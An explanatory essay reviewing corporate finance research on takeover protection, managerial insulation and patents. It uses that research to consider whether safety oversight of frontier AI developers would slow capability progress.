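# Does Safety Oversight Slow Frontier AI Progress? What Corporate Finance Evidence Says

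## The question, the theories and the measures

Corporate governance is the set of controls on the people who run a company. These include the board of directors, shareholder votes, the courts, and the possibility that another company will buy the firm and replace its managers. Economists have spent several decades measuring whether these controls change what companies invent. They rely mostly on natural experiments, in which an event such as a new state law or a close vote changed the rules for some companies but not for similar ones.

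A version of their question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some have a board committee or an outside trust with safety oversight, the power to review, delay or stop AI work because of the harm it could do. Would strengthening that power slow capability progress, the rate at which a developer's best models gain ability? Frontier developers are few and their oversight bodies are new, so nobody can answer this by comparing hundreds of them. Finance researchers can make that kind of comparison among ordinary companies, but the oversight they measure has a different purpose.

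### Performance monitoring and safety oversight

Most of the finance literature is about performance monitoring, in which a monitor checks profits or the share price on behalf of shareholders and punishes managers with dismissal or lower pay if results are poor. A safety overseer examines a model or a planned experiment and holds up the work if it seems dangerous, but the manager may keep both job and bonus. The beneficiaries also differ, since the people a dangerous model could hurt may own no shares in the company.

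These two kinds of control can conflict. If a chief executive held back a profitable model for six months of testing, a safety committee would approve, but a board that judged her on the year's profit might replace her. So a finding that closer performance monitoring raises or lowers invention is not, by itself, evidence that safety oversight would do the same. The finance results bear on AI developers only through mechanisms that both kinds of control share. The obvious candidate is fear, because managers who expect a sanction choose different projects. In this respect, a body that can dismiss the chief executive over safety is more like a performance monitor than a body that can only postpone a product is.

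The effect on progress also depends on what the overseer slows. Oversight of research bars or delays a line of work, such as a new training method, before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Oversight of training stops or postpones the large computing run that produces a model. Oversight of release keeps a finished model from customers but does not directly slow capability progress, because the company's researchers can keep using the model and building its successor while it undergoes safety tests. A long wait could still slow later work by reducing the company's revenue, and so its spending on computing. A ban on a line of research can set back progress far more than a delay, and the loss is hard to see afterwards because nobody finds out where the research would have led.

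### Managers with too little to fear, and managers with too much

Owners who hire managers bear agency costs, the losses when managers pursue their own goals with the owners' money. A common guess was that managers with a free hand build empires, buying and expanding for the sake of size. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested that guess on American factories, using the business combination laws that thirty US states passed between 1985 and 1991. These laws let a company's board block, for three to five years, the mergers and asset sales that a hostile buyer often needs to pay for the purchase. They are a form of managerial insulation, meaning any rule that makes managers or directors harder to remove, sue or outvote.

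Protected managers raised the pay of production workers by about 1% and of white-collar staff by about 4%. The chance that a firm closed or sold a plant in a given year fell by about two percentage points, from an average of 9%, and the chance that it opened or bought one fell by about the same amount, from an average of 6.5%. Firm size did not change detectably, so the managers were not building empires. Productivity and the return on capital both fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager, once safe, wants a quiet life and puts off difficult tasks such as facing down a union to close a plant or learning a new business to open one.

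If invention is another kind of hard project, insulation should reduce it. This is an inference, because building a factory differs from developing a technology. Julian Atanassov later tested it using patents. The result may also depend on how competitive a company's market is. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that operating performance dropped significantly after the same laws only in industries with weak competition. In competitive industries, managers are already under pressure because their company could lose its customers within a year.

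Fear of removal can itself do damage. In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, Stein (1988) assumed that shareholders know less than the manager. Suppose shares in a company are worth $100 because of research that will pay off in five years, but the cost of the research has pushed down this year's profit. Shareholders see the low profit and cannot tell good research from bad management, so the price falls to $70. A buyer offers $85. The offer looks generous, so the shareholders sell for $15 less than the shares are worth. A manager who foresees this cuts the research to keep profits up, and may do so even out of loyalty to the shareholders. In Stein's model, the amount of damage depends on what shareholders believe, how much the buyer knows that they do not, and how badly the manager wants to keep control.

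Removing the threat of a takeover would not remove all such short-sightedness. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) describes managers who sacrifice good investments to raise current earnings, even though investors aren't fooled. Investors expect every company to inflate its earnings and discount the figures accordingly, so managers keep inflating them because one who reported honestly would look worse than she is.

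Stein's mechanism depends on an overseer who judges from outside using a poor signal. Shareholders looking at an AI developer's quarterly losses may be in that position. A safety committee that reads internal test results and talks to the researchers is much better informed, and its members have no reason to care whether this year's profit is low. The fear Stein describes would apply to safety oversight mainly where the overseers know little about the work and can remove the people who do it.

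Chemmanur and Tian (2018), in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?*, call the two competing theories "management entrenchment" and "long-term value creation", and treat the choice between them as an empirical question. Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian (2014), in *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, argue instead that each is only "locally" correct. In their model, a manager chooses between a more and a less innovative project, like a drug company choosing between a new drug and a generic copy. The more innovative project has a higher expected payoff, but its early results vary more, and bad early results can lead to a takeover. When takeover pressure is very low, the manager is unlikely to lose her position, so she picks the more innovative project. At moderate pressure, she picks the less innovative one to protect her position. At very high pressure, a takeover is about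 equally likely whichever she picks, and the more innovative project brings a bigger premium (the extra price that a buyer pays), so she picks it again. Innovation plotted against takeover pressure is therefore U-shaped.

The rising half of that U probably has no counterpart in safety oversight, because it depends on the premium, and nobody pays a premium when a committee stops a project.

### A two-period example

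Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, combines the laziness in one theory and the fear in the other in a single model. A manager works for two periods. In each, she can shirk, use a known method (exploitation), or try a new method whose chance of success is unknown (exploration). Manso assumes that the new method looks worse than the known one at the start but better after one success, because otherwise there would be no dilemma.

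The following numbers are illustrative and meet his conditions. The known method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it works 80% of the time, or worthless, in which case it never works. Its chance of success on a first try is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, lower than the known method's 0.5.

Trying it, however, gives the manager information. A worthless method never works, so if the first try succeeds, she knows the method is good and will succeed again with probability 0.8. The first try fails with probability 0.6, which includes a 0.1 probability that the method is good but failed by chance. After a failure, the chance that the method is good is therefore one in six, and a second try would succeed only about 13% of the time, so she does better to go back to the known method.

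| Expected successes | Known method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second period, following a success | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Second period, following a failure | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| **Total if the manager keeps the job** | **1.00** | **1.02** |
| **Total if a first failure means dismissal** | **0.75** | **0.72** |

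A manager who is sure of her job tries the new method, because its total is 1.02 and the known method's is 1.00. If the board will dismiss her after a first failure, she loses everything in the third row. This lowers her total by 0.30 if she explores and by 0.25 if she does not, because exploring fails more often. Exploring is now slightly worse for her, so she stays with the known method. The company would have preferred her to explore, because it can hire a replacement who uses the known method in the second period, which leaves its own totals at 1.02 and 1.00.

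This result depends heavily on the short horizon. Adding a third period raises the new method's advantage for a secure manager from 0.02 to 0.14, because she can use a good method in two periods after finding it. Even if a first-period failure still means dismissal, she then tries the new method, because exploring yields 1.04, compared with 1.00 for not exploring. The threat of dismissal deters exploration most when the gain from a discovery is modest or comes after the manager expects to be gone.

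Pay can influence a manager's choice of method in the same way as job security. A bonus for success in the first period favours the known method, which earns it with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the new method. If the board pays only for two successes in a row, the new method earns the bonus with probability 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the known method. Manso shows that the cheapest contract that makes a manager explore also pays nothing for an early success alone, and pays a manager who fails and then succeeds more than one who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for the early failure, because failing is then the best available sign that the manager tried something new. Tolerance of early failure therefore favours exploration when it is combined with a reward for long-run success.

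Tolerating failure without the reward is less effective, because a manager whose job is secure can also do nothing. Manso shows that the threat of dismissal can help or hinder exploration, depending on whether the manager is more tempted to shirk or to retreat to the known method. The threat helps if the new method takes little more effort than the known one, because shirking is then the main danger. If the new method takes much more effort, the main danger is a retreat to the known one, and the threat hurts. Quiet life and myopia are therefore two cases of one model, and the empirical question is which case applies to a given company.

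One objection is that venture capitalists hold large stakes and watch their companies closely, yet have financed a great deal of innovation. Manso replies that a venture fund's partners are paid mainly through a share of eventual gains, which tempts them to keep a project going past the point where an owner would stop it. The founders, too, usually earn little until the company goes public or is sold. On this account, close monitoring does no harm as long as early failure is not punished.

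Some laboratory evidence supports this. Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand under different pay schemes and found that they explored more when the scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of the people on that scheme ended with the best location, against 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary pay for performance. The fixed wage, which removes the penalty for failure but adds no reward for success, therefore produced about half of the improvement over pay for performance. However, the participants didn't have careers at stake, and a lemonade stand has few ways to lose much money.

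Punishment for failure can be informal. Manso recounts how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and told the team in charge that 30% of the experiments should fail. In the first year only 10% did. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept them if they had too many failures.

The model also applies to oversight that carries no threat of dismissal. If a manager tries the new method and nobody tells her the result, her best next step is to return to the known one, for a total of 0.90, and exploring is pointless. Manso therefore finds that prompt feedback is essential to exploration, provided that bad news brings no penalty. Safety reviewers who test an AI model and report its faults early might supply some of that feedback.

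Manso's model does not include the power to stop work, but the same numbers can illustrate its effect. Suppose the manager's job is safe, but a committee may ban the new method after it has succeeded, which sends her back to the known one. A ban lowers her second-period chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5. If she expects a ban with probability *v*, exploring yields 1.02 − 0.12*v*, which falls below 1.00 once *v* exceeds one in six, or about 17%. With a third period, the threshold is about 58%. So a committee can discourage research without dismissing anyone, and before it has stopped anything, if managers expect it to stop successful projects often. It would discourage research much less if it seldom banned projects, or if managers could predict its decisions before choosing a project.

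### Counting invention

Researchers cannot observe exploration directly, so they use proxies. Sapra and colleagues measure the input to invention by research and development (R&D) spending as a share of sales, and the output by patents and the citations to them. They also divide patents by R&D dollars to see whether the spending became more productive. R&D spending is easy to find in company accounts, but it rises whether a company is wasting money on research or pursuing a promising idea, and as a share of sales it also rises when sales fall.

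A patent count measures output but gives a trivial patent the same weight as a fundamental one, so most studies also measure quality by how often later patents cite each patent. Average citations can mislead too, because a company that explores more should have more failures and more great successes, which may leave the average almost unchanged. Some researchers therefore look at both tails of the citation distribution, counting the company's patents that are never cited and those that rank among the most cited of their year and field. A rise in both tails suggests exploration, while more patents with a middling number of citations suggest that the company is refining what it already had.

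Patent counts are also too low for the last years of the data. The US patent database that Chemmanur and Tian use runs to 2006 and lists only granted patents, and the office takes about two years on average to grant one. Many applications from 2005 are therefore missing, so the count falls even if invention does not. Researchers usually correct for this by using earlier years to estimate the share of applications granted within a given time, then dividing the count by that share. If the share is 30% and a company has 30 patents, they credit it with 100. Citation counts need a similar correction because a patent from 2004 has had little time to be cited.

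Lerner and Seru (2022), in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data*, showed that such corrections can fail. The mix of inventors changes over time, and a correction that is right on average can be wrong for particular kinds of company. If the patent office takes four years to process patents in one field and two years in another, a common correction credits companies in the slow field with too few patents and companies in the fast field with too many. Lerner and Seru found that errors of this type can remain after the popular adjustments when researchers total patents by company, and that the errors are correlated with the companies' characteristics. Random error makes a result less precise, but an error that varies with industry or region can create a false effect if the companies under a new law are concentrated in one field. The risk is greatest in studies whose data end soon after the event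 they examine.

*Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the more basic doubt that patenting may not indicate how innovative a company is or what its science is worth. Researchers like patents partly because the data are free and cover decades, so the measure's popularity doesn't show that it is a good one. The doubt is especially serious for AI developers, because patents are a poor record of their progress.

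### Separating cause from coincidence

Companies with strict boards differ from companies with lax ones in many other ways, so simply comparing their patents shows little about the boards' effect. Two research designs are common in the literature because they avoid this problem.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an outcome at firms subject to a new rule with the change at firms that were not. Bertrand and Mullainathan illustrate it with Pennsylvania, which passed its business combination law in 1989. Suppose wages at Pennsylvania companies then rose by 3%. Some of that rise might have happened without the law, so New Jersey, which passed no such law that year, serves as a comparison. If wages there rose by 2%, the law's estimated effect is the difference, 1 percentage point.

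This comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. That is plausible because a state's takeover law covers the companies incorporated there, wherever their plants are, so plants in the same local economy can be compared. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, it covered a New York plant owned by a Delaware company but not one owned by a California company. Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked for effects in the year before a law passed, and found no significant ones for wages or plant closures. Plant openings, however, were 1.7 points above their usual level in the year before a law and about 1.5 points below it afterwards. Openings did fall below their usual level, but the earlier rise suggests that the two groups were not moving quite in parallel, so the evidence is weaker for openings than for closures.

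Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Chemmanur and Tian apply it to shareholder votes on removing antitakeover provisions, which are company rules that make a hostile takeover harder. A company where 90% of shareholders vote to remove a provision probably differs a great deal from one where 10% do, but companies with 51% and 49% support may differ only by luck, even though the proposal passes at one and fails at the other. If their patenting then diverges, the vote is the likely cause. The method fails if managers can manipulate the result of a close vote, so Chemmanur and Tian test for signs of manipulation around the cutoff. They also repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, where no effect should appear, and find none.

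The estimate is precise, but it holds only for companies whose shareholders were almost evenly split. A company whose founders control most of the votes will rarely be among them.

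## The state antitakeover laws of the 1980s

Bertrand and Mullainathan used business combination laws to study how protected managers run factories. Other economists then used the same laws to study many other aspects of company behavior, including innovation. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, count at least 78 further articles and working papers that rely on state antitakeover laws.

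All these laws were meant to weaken takeover pressure, the threat that an outside buyer will acquire a company against its managers' wishes and replace them. Takeover pressure depends on a company's share price, not on the harm it causes, so it is a poor model of safety oversight. The laws are more relevant to whether an AI developer's managers would become less inventive if they were shielded from shareholders so that they could put safety ahead of profit.

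### Why the laws looked like an experiment

Companies choose many of their own takeover defences, and those that expect a bid probably adopt the most. If well-defended companies have fewer patents, the defences may be the cause, or the companies may already have been in trouble, which attracted buyers. A state law seems to avoid this problem because it applies to every company incorporated in the state, including those that didn't ask for it.

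It also helps that Massachusetts passed its business combination law in July 1989 and many other states passed theirs in other years. A recession or stock market crash in any one year would hit companies with and without a law, so its effect should cancel out when researchers compare the two groups.

### Fewer patents, and less cited ones

Atanassov (2013) found in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* that after a state passed an antitakeover law, companies incorporated there produced significantly fewer patents than companies incorporated elsewhere, and later patents cited each of theirs less often. The fall in citations suggests that protected managers had not simply stopped filing trivial patents, which would have lowered the count but raised the average quality of the remaining patents.

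Most of the decline came two or more years after a law passed. Atanassov takes the delay as a sign that the laws caused the decline, which is reasonable, since a manager who cuts research this year will still be patenting the results of earlier work for a while. But the delay also means that other events could have contributed to the decline, and courts issued many rulings on takeovers in the late 1980s.

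He also found a smaller decline at companies with large shareholders or pension funds among their owners. This fits the quiet-life theory, in which protected managers avoid difficult projects unless someone else pushes them. It fits less well with Stein's theory that takeover threats make managers cut research, which predicts that invention would rise after the laws.

Evidence on research spending was less clear. *Adoption of antitakeover legislation and R&D expenditure* (Jain and Wasan, 2009) described earlier studies of antitakeover measures and R&D as inconsistent, and noted that each had looked at only one or a few measures. The patent result turned out to have the same problem.

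### The laws that the comparison left out

Business combination laws were one of five common types of antitakeover law that states passed after 1982. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker 2025) describes how each type works.

| Type of law | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Business combination | Delays a merger or large asset sale, usually for three to five years, once a buyer's stake passes a threshold |
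| Control share acquisition | Takes away the votes attached to a large new stake unless the other shareholders restore them |
| Fair price | Stops a buyer from paying a high price for control and a low price for the remaining shares, unless the board or a large majority of shareholders agrees |
| Poison pill | Confirms that a board may dilute a hostile buyer's stake by issuing shares to everyone else |
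| Constituency | Lets directors consider employees and other groups besides shareholders |

States often passed several of these laws at once. A researcher who records only the business combination law will attribute the other laws' effects to it.

Older laws cause a different difficulty. Between 1968 and 1981, 38 states adopted a first generation of antitakeover laws that were harsher than anything in the table. A buyer typically had to disclose its plans 10 to 30 days before making an offer, and the target could then ask a state official for a hearing to delay it. Some of these laws threatened the buyer's managers with prison for breaking the rules. The US Supreme Court effectively ended this regime in June 1982, in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*

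In Massachusetts, for example, the first law took effect in May 1976, so the state's companies had very strong protection until June 1982, much less until July 1989, and more again after that. A study with data from 1976 onward treats all the years before 1989 as a time of low protection, although protection was at its highest for nearly half of them. If patents fell after 1989, the researcher cannot tell whether they fell because protection was higher than in 1985 or because it was lower than in 1980. In a standard governance database, 90% of the companies under business combination laws had earlier been under a first-generation law.

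Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, an earlier draft of their 2018 article, tested how much this history matters for patents. They reproduced Atanassov's result exactly with data he gave them. When they added controls for the other antitakeover laws and the main court rulings, the link between business combination laws and both patents and citations disappeared.

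Two negative relationships remained. Companies had fewer patents and fewer citations after poison pill laws passed. The relationship with business combination laws was negative only among the small group of companies that had lobbied for them. The law was not a natural experiment for those companies, because they had sought it. A company lobbies for protection when it expects a bid, and it may expect one because its business is declining, in which case its patents might have fallen regardless of the law.

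In some of Karpoff and Wittry's tests, patents also fell after 1989, when a federal appeals court upheld Wisconsin's business combination law. The ruling could explain the decline, because managers could hardly rely on a law that a court might strike down. But in the same period, the Delaware courts strengthened boards' right to refuse an unwanted bid. Once Karpoff and Wittry controlled for the Delaware ruling, the decline linked to the Wisconsin ruling disappeared.

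They conclude that Atanassov may have been right about protection but wrong about which law provided it. The poison pill result deserves some caution because they tested several laws and rulings in the same analysis, and one of them may well look important by chance. But lawyers had long regarded the pill as the strongest defence, so they would have picked the poison pill law in advance as the one most likely to matter.

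Karpoff and Wittry also examined seven financial outcomes from earlier studies, such as profitability, cash and debt. With the added controls, business combination laws lost their statistically significant effect on four of the seven. Baker later reran these regressions and found that the estimates had changed less than the loss of significance suggests. A small change can move an estimate from just above the threshold of significance to just below it, and when he tested the changes, he could not distinguish them from zero. He did not test patents, so his objection doesn't show that Atanassov's original estimate was sound.

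### A U-shape instead of a slope

Sapra and colleagues also used all the laws, but they looked for the U-shape that their model predicts, with innovation lowest at moderate takeover pressure. Atanassov had looked only for an overall increase or decrease in innovation.

In that model, the innovative project is more likely to end in a takeover because its early results vary more. The manager's contract leads her to choose the project that maximizes the expected payoff plus the expected takeover premium, minus the expected loss of the private benefits she gets from being in charge.

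In an illustrative example, the innovative project is worth 100 and the routine one 99. A buyer pays a premium of 6 for a company with the innovative project and 3 for one with the routine project. The manager values her job at 15.

| Takeover pressure | Chance of takeover, innovative / routine | Total, innovative project | Total, routine project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% / 1% | 100 + 0.12 − 0.30 = 99.82 | 99 + 0.03 − 0.15 = 98.88 |
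| Moderate | 30% / 10% | 100 + 1.80 − 4.50 = 97.30 | 99 + 0.30 − 1.50 = 97.80 |
| High | 60% / 55% | 100 + 3.60 − 9.00 = 94.60 | 99 + 1.65 − 8.25 = 92.40 |

The manager chooses the routine project only at moderate pressure, where innovating triples her chance of losing her position.

In this example, monitoring from inside the company would do the most good at moderate pressure. Suppose an active board halves the manager's private benefits, perhaps by cutting her perks, so that she values her position at 7.5. At moderate pressure, the innovative project's lead changes from −0.5 to +1.0, and she switches to it. The same reform adds less than 0.1 to the lead at low pressure and less than 0.4 at high pressure, where she was already innovating. This kind of monitoring helps because it gives the manager less reason to protect her job. A safety committee would not have that effect, since it reviews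 the work and doesn't change her perks.

To test the U-shape, Sapra and colleagues scored each state by its number of antitakeover laws and measured how R&D spending, patents and citations changed with the score. In a state with no such laws, as Delaware was before 1988, one more law cut annual patents by 8.7% and citations by 14.9%. In a state with four, such as Indiana, one more law raised patents by 11.5% and citations by 19.1%. The first law cut R&D as a share of sales by 4% of its average, and the fifth raised it by 12% of its average. These figures imply that patents were lowest at about two laws.

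The U shape might explain Atanassov's result. More than half of US public companies are incorporated in Delaware, which moved along the falling side of the U when it went from having no antitakeover law to having one. An average over all companies would then show a decline even if some companies elsewhere became more inventive.

Sapra and colleagues did more than most researchers to rule out other causes. A state may pass takeover laws when its economy is in trouble, and the trouble itself could change how much companies invent. To test this, they collected by hand the patents of subsidiaries located outside the parent company's state of incorporation. A slump in Indiana should not affect an Indiana company's laboratory in Texas, but an Indiana takeover law protects the managers who fund that laboratory. The U-shape appeared in these patents too. It also remained when they excluded companies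 from California, Delaware and Massachusetts, and when they allowed each state and each industry its own trend over time.

The score is the weak point because it counts every law equally, so a constituency law adds as much to it as a poison pill law. The rising side of the U depends on states that already had several laws and passed another. Legal scholars argue that most of these laws gave managers no real protection. If that is true of the last law a state passed, something else must have caused the rise in patents.

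### The pill that every company already had

Their argument starts with the poison pill. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a hostile buyer has acquired 20 of them. The board gives every other shareholder the right to buy one new share for $5 for each share they hold. They buy 80, which brings in $400. The company is now worth $1,400 and has 180 shares, so each is worth $7.78. The buyer's stake has shrunk from 20% to 11% of the company and from $200 to $156 in value. The threat of this loss is enough to deter buyers.

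A board can adopt a poison pill in a day, without asking shareholders, as soon as a bid appears. Even a company without a pill is therefore protected, and lawyers call this protection the shadow pill. Delaware's supreme court approved pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law, and the other states soon accepted them. A hostile buyer's only remaining option is to persuade shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel the pill. A business combination law does little to stop that, since the new directors can also approve the merger.

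In a 2016 Stanford Law Review article, Catan and Kahan argued that the state antitakeover laws could hardly have changed managers' behaviour, because the laws barely changed managers' risk of losing their jobs. They also reran three influential studies and traced each result to errors in the data or the design. They concluded, in a line Baker quotes, that "decades of empirical studies have yielded little empirical knowledge."

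Karpoff and Wittry reply that directors who adopt a poison pill against shareholders' wishes can damage their own careers. Some will therefore hesitate to use one, so a law that blocks the bid for them still adds protection. Baker finds this hard to accept, because directors who rely on a state law are also refusing an offer that shareholders may want, and it is unclear why investors would punish one refusal and forgive the other.

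Part of the dispute can be tested, because hostile takeovers should have become rarer if the laws protected managers. Cain, McKeon and Solomon studied five decades of hostile bids and found that fair price laws reduced them. So the strongest version of the legal objection, that none of the statutes mattered, is probably wrong. But the objection is still a serious problem for studies of business combination laws alone, and for any score that treats five laws as equally protective.

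### When earlier adopters serve as the comparison

A newer criticism is statistical and would apply even if every law had worked as intended. When states pass laws in different years, the standard calculation sometimes compares a state that has just passed a law with one that passed its law years earlier. If a law's effect grows over time, this comparison gives a biased estimate.

Suppose that companies in each of two states start with 100 patents a year. In both states, the law reduces this by an average of 4 in its first four years and 12 in the next four.

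| Patents per year | 1985–88 | 1989–92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, law in 1985 | 96 | 88 | −8 |
| State B, law in 1989 | 100 | 96 | −4 |

If State A serves as the comparison for State B, the estimated effect of State B's law is −4 minus −8, or a gain of 4 patents, even though the law reduced patents in both states. The standard method averages comparisons like this with sound ones, so the result depends on how much weight each kind gets.

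Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) showed that correcting the problem substantially changed published results across finance, accounting and law. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) re-estimated 355 results from 40 papers in business journals. Depending on which of two corrected methods he used, 18% to 25% of the comparisons changed sign, but only 7% to 10% both changed sign and differed significantly.

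This error may have led Atanassov to underestimate the decline in patents. He reported an effect that grew with time, as in the example, and in such cases the error tends to make a real decline look smaller and can't easily produce a false one.

Baker's other tests are more damaging to this literature. He took the seven financial outcomes from Karpoff and Wittry's study and estimated the gap between companies with and without a law in each of the five years before and after it passed. If a law causes a change, the gap should open after the law passes. For business combination laws, he found either no clear gap or one that began to open earlier. When he also limited the comparison group to companies without a law, most of the estimates were close to zero.

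The evidence that poison pill laws had an effect looked somewhat stronger at first. The laws seemed to raise debt and overhead costs and perhaps to lower profitability for a short time. Under a second corrected method, none of these effects was statistically significant. Return on assets fell by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 1.1. Baker has shown that the evidence for an effect is poor, but a moderately large one could still exist.

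Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. Garvey and Hanka, in one of the first studies of these laws, found that protected companies reduced their debt, as theory predicts for managers who want an easier life. In Karpoff and Wittry's regressions, however, debt rose by about two cents per dollar of assets.

All these estimates are less reliable because more than half of the companies are incorporated in Delaware. Anything else that happened to Delaware companies around 1988 will look like an effect of the law. Researchers also usually measure uncertainty as if each state were a separate trial of the law, and the usual formulas for statistical error do not work well when some states have far more companies than others.

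### Eighty papers on one set of laws

The number of studies that use these laws is itself a problem. Suppose the laws had no effect, and 80 researchers each tested a different outcome at the usual 5% significance level. About four would find an effect by luck, and their papers would be the most likely to be published. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath and co-authors, 2023) therefore argues that the standard of proof should rise with each new outcome that researchers test on the same event. The usual threshold is a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2. Under the simplest correction for 80 tests, it would be about 3.4. The paper applies its corrections to two cases, one of which is business combination laws.

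Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, checked such papers directly. They had AI agents rebuild the data behind 324 papers on 13 natural experiments and repeat each paper's main analysis in every reasonable way, varying choices such as the control variables, the years covered and the outcome definition. Thirty-one of the papers, including Atanassov's, study business combination laws. The sample excludes studies that score several laws together, as Sapra and colleagues did.

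Across the whole sample, the average finding kept its direction and was significant at the 10% level in 25% of the versions. Judged on direction alone, it held in 68%. The average share meeting both criteria ranged from 14% to 43% across individual experiments, so findings on business combination laws, taken together, failed to meet both in most versions. For these laws, the agents always used a test designed for a small number of states, which is stricter than the one in most of the original papers. Gao and Xiao stress that a low share does not prove a finding false, because a true effect can also weaken when measured with more noise.

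Their results only partly support Heath and co-authors. Findings from heavily reused experiments were no weaker on average than findings from other experiments. But among papers that used the same experiment, the findings of later papers were somewhat less likely to keep their direction.

How far an outcome is from the original event seems to matter more. Findings about what an event changed directly held up in 65% of versions, although only eight papers made such claims. For more remote outcomes, the share was between 22% and 26%. Patents are a remote outcome of a takeover law, which affects them only if it makes a bid less likely, the manager notices and cares, she changes the research budget or the choice of projects, and the laboratory's output changes as a result.

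### What survives

The evidence that business combination laws reduced invention is weak. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for other laws and rulings in Atanassov's data, the decline disappeared except at companies that had sought the protection. The finding that large shareholders limited the decline is therefore also in doubt, since the laws may not have caused one.

The decline in patents after poison pill laws is more likely to be a real effect. It comes from the same data, and it concerns the defence that lawyers consider the strongest. But Baker's results for other outcomes are a reason to expect the decline to shrink under newer methods. If it is real, firms whose managers had more protection from takeovers invented less, as the quiet-life theory predicts.

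The U-shape plausibly explains why studies disagree, and careful tests support it, but it depends on a count of laws that may not measure takeover pressure. The claim that a little protection reduces innovation is easier to believe than the claim that a fifth law increases it.

This evidence does not show that protecting managers from shareholders is harmless, and it gives little support to the hope that protection makes companies more inventive. Nor does it clearly show that an AI developer would invent less if it shielded its managers so that they could hold back a dangerous model. The 1980s laws may also be a poor guide to this question, because a company whose founders control most of the votes already faces almost no takeover pressure, and more protection against hostile buyers would hardly change its managers' position.

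## Close votes on takeover defences and the Massachusetts staggered-board law

The state laws applied to every company incorporated in the state, and many of them probably protected managers very little. Two later studies examine defences that were stronger or that individual companies chose, and both find that companies produced more patents when their managers were insulated from shareholders. A third study, about directors, supports the same conclusion. In all three, as with the state laws, the pressure came from shareholders who wanted better returns, not from anyone concerned with safety.

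### Proposals that narrowly passed

Shareholders of a US company can ask for a vote on removing one of its takeover defences, such as a poison pill or a staggered board, on which only some directors, usually a third, stand for election each year. Chemmanur and Tian found 1,380 votes on such proposals between 1997 and 2006. They kept the 233 in which support came within 10 percentage points of the 50% needed to pass, and compared the companies' patents over the next three years.

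Where a proposal passed, the logarithm of one plus the number of patents was 0.627 lower in the first year. The one is added because many companies have no patents and zero has no logarithm. Since *e* to the power −0.627 is 0.53, one plus the number of patents fell by 47%, so a company that would have filed 9 patents would file about 4.3. The drop was 49% in the second year and 44% in the third. Citations per patent hardly changed at first but were about 15% lower in the second and third years.

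These effects are suspiciously large. Across all 3,474 companies in their data, Chemmanur and Tian found that each additional defence, out of a possible 24, was associated with about 9% more patents the following year. The close votes imply that removing a single defence reduces patents by more than five times that percentage. Shareholders may target the strongest defences, but that would probably explain only part of the gap.

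The votes are also only recommendations. Before 2003, boards rarely carried out even the proposals that won a majority, and 144 of the 233 close votes took place before that year. Chemmanur and Tian reply that this doesn't bias the comparison, because companies on either side of the line should have been equally willing to drop a defence. They are right, but low compliance makes the size of the effect harder to believe. If half the boards complied, and the vote mattered only when they did, removing a defence would have to cut patents by 71% to produce the estimated effect. Alternatively, losing a vote may frighten managers into cutting research even if the defence stays, in which case the estimate includes the effect of a public rebuke from shareholders as well as the loss of a defence.

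A 10-point window is also wide, since it counts 41% support as a narrow defeat and 59% as a narrow win. The next table shows the first-year estimates for narrower windows, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Distance from 50% | Votes | Change in patents | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 233 | −47% | −63% to −22% |
| Within 5 points | 145 | −65% | −83% to −27% |
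| Within 2 points | 58 | −41% | −88% to +187% |
| Within 1 point | 40 | +101% | −72% to +1,330% |

The closest votes, whose outcomes are most nearly random, are too few to support a conclusion, so the result depends on wider windows, where the companies are less alike. Chemmanur and Tian acknowledge that their results weaken as the window narrows and suggest that small samples are the reason.

Even very close votes may not be decided by luck. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, examined proposals from 2003 to 2016 and found that management won a disproportionate share of the close ones. They conclude that researchers cannot routinely use regression discontinuity on shareholder votes. If managers win by lobbying shareholders skilfully, companies where proposals fell just short of 50% have more capable managers than those where proposals just passed it, and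 may therefore file more patents. Chemmanur and Tian found no significant sign of such a pattern in their own data. Most of their close votes are earlier, when managers had less reason to fight because they could ignore the result. But the votes that managers were least likely to influence also did the least to remove defences.

### Opaque companies and competitive markets

Stein's theory of short-sighted managers predicts that insulation will help most where outsiders find a company hard to value. To test this, Chemmanur and Tian split the close votes by how much stock analysts disagreed about a company's earnings. A successful proposal reduced patents by 79% in the first year where analysts disagreed more, but had no significant effect where they disagreed less.

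Patents also fell more in more competitive industries, by 64%, compared with a statistically insignificant 14% in less competitive ones. This fits Giroud and Mueller's finding that the state laws harmed performance only where competition was weak. Where rivals already keep managers working, protection from shareholders mainly removes the fear of a bad quarter. Each half of the sample has only 109 to 124 votes in the first year, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. Frontier AI developers have both features, since they have close competitors and outsiders struggle to value their research.

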